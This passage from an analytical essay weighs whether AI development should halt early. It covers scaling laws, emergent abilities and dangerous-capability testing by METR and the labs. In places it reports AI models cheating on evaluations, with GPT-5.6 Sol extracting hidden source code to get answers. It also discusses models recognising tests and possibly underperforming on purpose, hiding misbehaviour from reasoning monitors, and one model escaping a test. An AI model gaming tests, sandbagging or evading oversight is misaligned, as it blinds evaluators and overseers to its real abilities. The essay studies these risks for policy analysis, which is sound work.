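Krueger believes the lag is growing because AI companies are getting richer, society is coming to depend on their products, and the world has more chips and data centres every month. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that verification becomes harder if the hardware spreads or more companies learn to manufacture it. MIRI adds that once many people have AI systems able to do AI research, inspectors will struggle to enforce any limits on research. Krueger uses the same point against researchers who would rather stop later, when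 they would have stronger models to study.

However, the incidents of 2026 helped persuade more than 70 British MPs and peers to support a ban, which is some evidence that political will can grow even as the technical obstacles do. Waiting would make a halt easier only if political will grew faster than those obstacles.

A single country could stop sooner, but Krueger objects that its pause would end as soon as others caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China alone, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years.

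The stopping lag also creates a difficulty for advocates of a treaty. If the threshold is very close, a halt that takes three years will come too late. An early halt by treaty helps only if the danger is near enough to justify it and far enough away for governments to finish negotiating. Christiano's reasons for slowing down now also concern timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his fear that slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance would be "very costly and painful", partly because the laboratories are so poorly protected against theft. Christiano also doubts that existing methods of risk assessment would reveal the problem in time. He therefore accepts much of the fourth premise, but instead of halting now he would slow down, so that people can build the security and institutions they need to stop later.

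### Does "stop now" follow?

Not knowing where the danger threshold lies does not by itself justify an early halt. Doctors testing a new drug on people for the first time do not know what dose would be fatal. They start with a low dose and raise it in steps, because they expect milder symptoms to appear first and can withhold the next dose when they do. Their ignorance is a reason to proceed carefully. Advocates of an early halt need to show that AI is different, either because the first serious failure might be fatal or because nobody could stop the next step in scaling.

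Early-halt advocates also need a reason to think the threshold is near. Saying it "could be anywhere" doesn't establish how likely the next increase in compute is to cross it. Two people who don't know where the threshold is can give very different probabilities. If one thinks it is equally likely to fall within any of the next five tenfold increases in compute, the next increase has a 20% chance of crossing it. If the other thinks the range is fifty such increases, the chance is 2%.

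MIRI's researchers have argued separately that the threshold may be near. In *The Problem* (August 2025), Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to behave much like earlier technologies. But in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, and says people should take this possibility seriously. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects altogether the idea that AI is approaching a sharp transition. It also disputes the balance of harms, arguing that a halt could deprive people of new vaccines and of help against climate change or an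 asteroid strike.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, wants a pause now rather than after such disputes end, because he expects several basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure reflects those disagreements, and he does not claim it is precise. Disagreement among informed people is a fair reason to doubt anyone who is sure the threshold is far away. It is a weaker reason for settling on 50%, because experts could be just as divided over a risk of 1%.

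Another way to reach the conclusion is to shift the burden of proof to developers. If they had to show that a training run was safe before starting it, they could not do so without knowing the threshold, and so could not start. Krueger reasons this way about the July attack, arguing in comments on LessWrong that OpenAI should have to demonstrate, to a very high level of confidence, that no copy of the escaped model had left its servers, even if people thought it unlikely that one had. That demand is reasonable for a model that has already broken out of a test, but applying it to every large training run needs a further defence. Makers of ordinary software, such as spreadsheet programs, do not have to prove that their products could not cause a catastrophe, so asking this of AI developers is justified only if the catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough.

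## Can new abilities be predicted from the size of a training run?

Developers can forecast a planned model's prediction error very accurately. If they could forecast its abilities equally well, the second premise of the early-halt argument would fail, because someone could calculate in advance how much more training would reach the danger threshold. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities can be forecast. They have become much better at forecasting scores on familiar tests, such as school mathematics, but they still mostly cannot predict when a particular dangerous ability will arise.

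### What a scaling law predicts

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Its loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. Developers average this over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training.

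Within a family of models that share the same methods and data, a formula called a scaling law describes how the average loss falls as the models grow. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the most widely used version is:

loss = e + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of text fragments used in training. Researchers choose the values of e, a, b, α and β that best fit the results from a series of small models, then insert the N and D of a much larger one. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, but e remains, because no amount of reading makes the next word of a new text fully predictable.

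A shorter version uses only training compute, C, and sets the avoidable part of the loss to c / C^γ. If γ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the avoidable loss by about 11%.

The loss curve is smooth partly because the loss is an average over many predictions. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with those they need most often, and that they may learn each one suddenly. As *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises the idea, smooth overall progress can hide these jumps.

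Suppose one fragment in 10,000 depends on a certain calculation. If a model learns the calculation, and so raises its probability for those fragments from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. A developer watching the loss would not notice. The developer also could not have known beforehand whether the next small improvement in loss would bring this skill or a better memory for place names.

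Loss does give some information about a model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mix of text tend to have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. But the curve that links loss to ability varies greatly between tasks, and on some tasks models get worse for a while as the loss falls. A developer can use a scaling law to predict how much compute it will take to reach a given loss, but someone still has to test what the model can do at that loss.

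### Abilities that appeared abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They accepted that loss falls predictably with scale, over a range of more than ten-million-fold, but argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear only in larger models and could not be predicted from the results of smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against training compute, mostly using results that other researchers had already collected on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. A typical test gave the model a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57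 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

Some of these jumps were very large. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Results on a test called Word in Context show that experts can misjudge what a larger training run will achieve. The model has to decide how a word is being used in a sentence. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even in their largest versions, which were trained with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be at fault and proposed trying a different kind of network. Google then trained PaLM, which had much the same design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance.

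Scale also changed which techniques worked. Getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering was no better than asking for the answer directly until training runs reached about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions worsened their performance at 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, but improved it at 10^23. A developer who tried either technique only on small models would have dropped it.

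The amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much as GPT-3 to start doing arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the requirement. They also had few models to compare, and with none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, they couldn't distinguish a steep but smooth rise from a sudden jump.

### How scoring can create a jump

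*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers graded the answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which required the model either to match the correct text exactly or to rank the correct option first. A small model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right received the same zero as one that wrote nonsense.

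Their explanation is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k parts right with probability p^k. For a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, the results are:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who graded each step would see a system gradually go from good to very good, but someone who graded only finished tasks would see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The second grader might also miss the start of the improvement, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each task is more likely than not to fail all 50 tasks in a test.

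Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how it is measured, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong characters instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score that gave credit for putting more probability on the right option. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by grading them harshly, in a field where they knew of no earlier reports of it.

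They acknowledge that errors are not independent, which matters a great deal for AI agents. An agent might get 90% of the steps in a 20-step task right, then learn to notice its mistakes and retry each failed step once. If the second try is also 90% reliable, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 12% to 82%. A test that measured only first attempts would show no change.

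Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) contrasts the result with the pause letter's warning about emergent capabilities. In it, Schaeffer remarks that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." This goes further than the experiments, which show that researchers who already know about a jump can often find a score that improves smoothly instead. To predict an ability, researchers would have to choose the right score beforehand and know what value it must reach before a model can do the whole task.

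### Jumps that survive gentler scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring objection in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found the loss was improving while the scores were still flat, which supports the objection. But they could not tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise. They also doubted that strict grading of long answers fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

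Later work found that some jumps remained under smoother scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and on a test of common sense. Even by this measure, the models showed no progress up to a certain point and then improved.

Schaeffer himself helped to explain why smoother scoring is not enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark of science questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the figure fell to 40%.

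The wrong options matter because a model can give the correct answer a higher probability than before and still choose another. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 20%, while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%. The model, which used to answer correctly, now gets the question wrong. To forecast its score, a developer would have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer too, and giving partial credit did not remove this difficulty.

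Some abilities also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task in which a network must look up one item to find the next. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs a minimum number of layers, or successive stages of calculation, to solve the task at a given difficulty, however its answers are scored. The task is artificial, though, and frontier models already have many layers.

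Chance also plays a part, because a network's random starting weights depend on a number called a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their seeds. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and another that mostly failed. The chance of a network succeeding rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained just one network at each size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score.

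The researchers saw the same split in real language models. They reset the final layers of a model with half a billion parameters 80 times, and each time trained it further on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time. These are small models and a modest skill. Nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run 80 times to see whether the pattern holds there. If it does, a small-scale trial may miss an ability because of an unlucky random seed.

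### Forecasts from smaller models

Simple extrapolation has a poor record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. One test of common sense produced a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down pattern in another, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

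Their strict standard counts a steep S-shaped rise as a failure even if a different formula might fit it. They acknowledge that better techniques may solve some of the problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Krajewski and colleagues, in which accuracy often followed a simple function of compute as long as the researchers kept conditions constant.

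Ruan and colleagues got better results by relying less on compute. They collected scores for 77 public models on eight ordinary benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. The largest, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own. They used these factors to predict performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. A smooth S-shaped curve fitted to 47 weaker models predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones well. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up when they checked them against 20 newer models four months later.

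Predictions from training compute were much less accurate, because some developers get far more ability out of the same compute than others. This limits the method's usefulness to a regulator. Ruan and colleagues could predict a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, but those scores exist only after training. A developer could first estimate the easier-task scores from compute within a single model family, as long as the methods stayed the same.

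The harder problem is to forecast an ability while every existing model still fails. When Snell and colleagues took it up in 2024, they knew of no method that could do this. They noticed that if they trained a small model on examples of a task, it began to succeed earlier than it otherwise would, and that more examples moved the starting point further. They described a model's score with a simple formula:

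score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls below E, and then rises at a rate set by A. Snell and colleagues varied the number of training examples, measured how E shifted, and extrapolated to find E for a model that had received almost no examples. On four benchmarks, their estimate was accurate to within 0.1 units of loss. In some cases they could predict this value from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

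van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since extended the range considerably. Instead of training small models on the task, they gave them help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. A model that scores nearly zero unaided may score 10% with a small hint and 40% with a large one. They found that more help had roughly the same effect as more compute, so they could fit one curve to both and then read off what a larger model would do with no help at all.

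Their most impressive forecast was for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. The prediction from a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

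This weakens the claim that nobody can see an ability before it appears, and van Adrichem and colleagues hope that safety teams will use the method to anticipate dangerous capabilities. But the method has practical limits. For the GSM8K forecast, they had to train several models of each size with different seeds, because using only one model per size raised the average error from 3.3 points to 10.2. They also guided the small models with a stronger one that could see the solutions, and a frontier developer may have no stronger model to use.

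The main obstacle is that the method needs solved examples. A developer could probably supply them for known kinds of cyberattack, by replaying part of a successful intrusion and letting the model finish, but not for attacks that no person or machine has yet devised. Changes in how models are developed from one generation to the next also make these forecasts less reliable, as they do forecasts of loss. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute, which Snell and colleagues achieved, equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

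### Steady averages and sudden particulars

Measures that combine many abilities have been much easier to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate gives about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put that month's new leader at 167.

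Even this trend has changed speed. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so extending the earlier line would have predicted much weaker models than exist now.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose much more abruptly than Epoch's index. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March, the best score of any frontier model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September on the standard software for running the test. Epoch's index would have gained only about seven points in those six months at its usual pace.

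In hindsight, progress on ARC-AGI-3 may also have been fairly smooth. Scores rose from about 0.5% in March to about 30% in July and just over 60% in September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they fit a smooth S-shaped curve. In March, however, forecasters had only scores near zero, which were about as consistent with a breakthrough in six months as with one in six years.

Both series mix larger training runs with better methods, so neither shows the effect of compute alone. Scores also depend on the software around a model. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a different set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Even with the exact size of the training run and a perfect formula for what that size would achieve, a forecaster would have needed to know which software people would connect to the model.

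### What survives if the jumps are artefacts?

If the scoring critique were completely right, early-halt advocates could no longer claim that a dangerous ability might appear without measurable signs of progress. A developer could divide a feared task into steps, measure how well small models do on each, and increase compute gradually. That would strengthen the case for a conditional pause.

But the all-or-nothing result would still be the one that affects people. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a power station has not broken in. Snell and colleagues make the same point against the critique, arguing that what policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A smooth curve also does not guarantee a precise forecast. If a developer expects accuracy per step to be between 93% and 97%, the chance of completing a 20-step task is between 23% and 54%, and the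 risk might be tolerable at one end of that range but not at the other.

All these forecasting methods also require someone to have thought of testing for the ability, and early-halt advocates say that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities. Progress on a task that nobody is measuring will take people by surprise even if it is smooth. Epoch's index also can't show when an AI will be able to do AI research by itself, because nobody knows what score such a system would have.

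The second premise's claim that "nobody can tell" is therefore too strong for a familiar task with worked solutions, if the developer keeps the same methods, but it is still mostly true of the particular abilities that might make AI uncontrollable. Unpredictable abilities can also arrive late, as success on Word in Context did, so unpredictability alone does not show that the threshold is near.

If frontier models behave like the small networks that Zhao and colleagues trained with different random seeds, no single amount of compute would separate safe runs from dangerous ones. The chance of acquiring an ability would rise gradually over a range of sizes, so a cap within that range would reduce the risk without removing it. Two runs of the same size could also turn out differently, so one harmless model would not prove that the next run of that size was safe.

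## Can tests show that a model is close to the danger threshold?

Developers can test each model once it exists, even if nobody can forecast a dangerous ability before training. If tests showed how far a model was from the danger threshold, governments could let training continue and still stop it in time. By late 2026, testers could often show that a model had a particular skill, such as breaking into computers. They found it much harder to show that a model lacked a skill, and they had no comparable test for the ability to escape human control.

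### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to show whether a model could do something harmful if it tried. Testers start with a threat, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, and work out which skills it would require. They then write harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as stealing a file from a simulated network. Finally, they give the model the tools it would have in a real attack and count how often it succeeds.

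METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, runs the best-known series of tests of general ability, mostly on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect a new model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work on a task. They adjust this set-up on a few practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons, which is called elicitation. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, look for cheating, and check that it had enough computation to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

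METR sums up the results as a time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

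A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, clearer instructions or another try. If attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of completing a simulated break-in will probably fail all of 50 attempts, but a criminal who ran it 500 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

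Testers therefore rely on indirect evidence to argue that a model cannot do something. In November 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or spreading copies of itself out of control. Its horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and it differed only incrementally from GPT-5, which METR had already examined. Automating a laboratory's research would involve projects that take people weeks or months, so the model would still have fallen well short even if the estimate had been far too low.

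### The measurement ceiling

Testers can estimate the limit of a model's ability only if it completes some tasks and fails others. In 2026 METR began to run out of tasks that the best models failed. It had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Only five took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

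Five tasks are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. A model that could do 55% of such tasks would complete all five about one time in twenty. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR put its horizon at 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

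Cheating made matters worse in June. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
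| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and none of the three methods is obviously correct. If a model steals the answer, evaluators can't tell from that attempt whether it could have done the task. But the model has demonstrated some skill at getting round restrictions, which matters more for control than the programming task did.

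METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It also placed the model below Critical for self-improvement. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the policy in which OpenAI defines dangerous capabilities. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR was probably right. But advocates of an early halt fear a model that departs from the trend, and anyone who argues from the trend assumes that this model did not.

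Errors in the human completion times add further uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, while hardly changing how fast they double.

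The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's position on it. Horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 2.3-fold error would shift a forecast by about five months, while the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth. Both calculations assume a known danger threshold, but nobody knows which horizon is dangerous.

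On 20 November METR published results from harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

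These failures give testers an upper limit again, at least for judgement. However, people have to judge whether a research idea is any good, which is slower than having a program check whether code works, and they may disagree.

### Test scores and real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have a definite right answer. Agents do worse on the messier work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore a few hours, well below the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

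Agents' performance also depended on the kind of work. In October's breakdown, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would finish it alone about 7% of the time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, fully automated AI research is further away than the test results suggest. But in OpenAI's figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

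Horizons vary even more between fields. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. So a model could be far better than human experts at finding security flaws and still be unable to run a stolen data centre.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem: AI capability has no scale with equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same change in temperature wherever it starts, but ten more points on a benchmark might be a small improvement or a huge one. Tests can usually rank two models, but they cannot show that one of them is 80% of the way to the danger threshold. That claim would have no clear meaning even if someone knew where the threshold was.

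### Hidden abilities

Testers can miss an ability because they have not found the right set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software than with a different set-up, so a tester who used only the standard software would have reported a weakness that users could remove the same day.

Outside testers often have little time to look for better methods, while criminals who stole a model's weights could experiment for months. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It described the work as preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

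A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's test environment. Such a model could in principle fail on purpose. In 2025 METR considered deliberate failure unlikely for GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

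Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model reasons openly. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so visibly, because this suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An honest model and a skilled deceiver could then produce the same test results, and METR believes nobody could tell them apart without deep access to the company's internal systems.

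### "Cannot rule out"

When tests neither demonstrate an ability nor rule it out, the developer has to choose which mistake to risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* presents this as a precaution. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter controls.

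OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, about seven months after the first High launch. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. Its September system card places Claude Opus 5.5 past CB-1 but short of CB-2. Anthropic had also placed an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, below CB-2, although it found that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Deciding when serious help for experts becomes help with a novel weapon is partly a matter of judgement. The most direct test would be to try to make the weapon, and testers can't responsibly do that.

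OpenAI's precaution requires the developer to show that a model is below the danger threshold. This becomes harder as models solve the most difficult tasks in the tests, so restrictions will arrive earlier. Applying the same rule to loss of control would amount to an early halt.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the development that worries MIRI most. A company reaches this threshold when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, so that two years of progress take one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the pace of progress had less than doubled. It then let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks inside the company.

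The speed-up measured at Anthropic is too close to twofold to settle the question. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes findings that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR got 1.97 when it checked the August claim against Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

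People who accepted the data still disagreed about what it meant. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so the figure is closer to 1.7 if only that part counts. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would have caused a one-off jump, and that the remaining trend was only 1.4 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

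Outsiders could not settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR has access only because the company allows it, which limits METR's ability to act as a check.

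*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because only the first is about a particular model. But even after months of unusually close measurement, Anthropic relied partly on a forecast to declare the threshold met.

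According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after finishing a frontier model before using it in research on later ones, which would be barely enough time for one of METR's standard time-horizon evaluations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

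### Which dangers can tests bracket?

The same events support a more favourable view of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic named their thresholds in advance and recognised when their models were reaching them. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while still unsure, and restricted the model's hacking skills before releasing it. A supporter of a conditional pause could fairly say that the warning system worked, even though the companies chose to continue.

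Testing worked best for hacking, because testers can safely watch a model attack a simulated company network, which is much like a real one, and see clearly whether it gets in. They can also raise the difficulty gradually, from a neglected server to a well-defended network. The tasks a model completes show the minimum it can do, and the tasks it keeps failing roughly indicate its upper limit.

Biological testing is less direct, because testers can find out whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory procedures but have to infer what it would add to a weapons project. For AI research, they can measure how often agents complete tasks and how fast a company's models improve, though the uncertainty range of METR's estimate spanned both sides of Anthropic's line.

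Escaping human control is much harder to test. Whether a model could do it depends on how well people defend themselves, how many copies of it are running, whether other AI systems help, and whether the model tries. A sealed test leaves out most of these conditions, but a fully realistic one might let the model escape.

Testers can still measure some of the skills involved, such as a model's ability to find security flaws, copy itself to another machine or deceive a monitor. A model that fails badly at all of them is very probably below the danger threshold, which is why METR could reasonably clear the models of 2025. That argument no longer works once models master some of these skills. If a model hacks superbly but plans poorly, its successors might become uncontrollable within one generation or only after many.

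But the fact that tests can no longer set an upper limit on a model's abilities is not evidence that the threshold is near, and neither is the unpredictability of new abilities. If METR cannot tell whether a model's horizon is 11 hours or 270, the model may be more or less dangerous than people fear. Whether one of the next few generations could cross the threshold depends largely on how quickly AI improves.

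## How fast could AI pass from manageable to uncontrollable?

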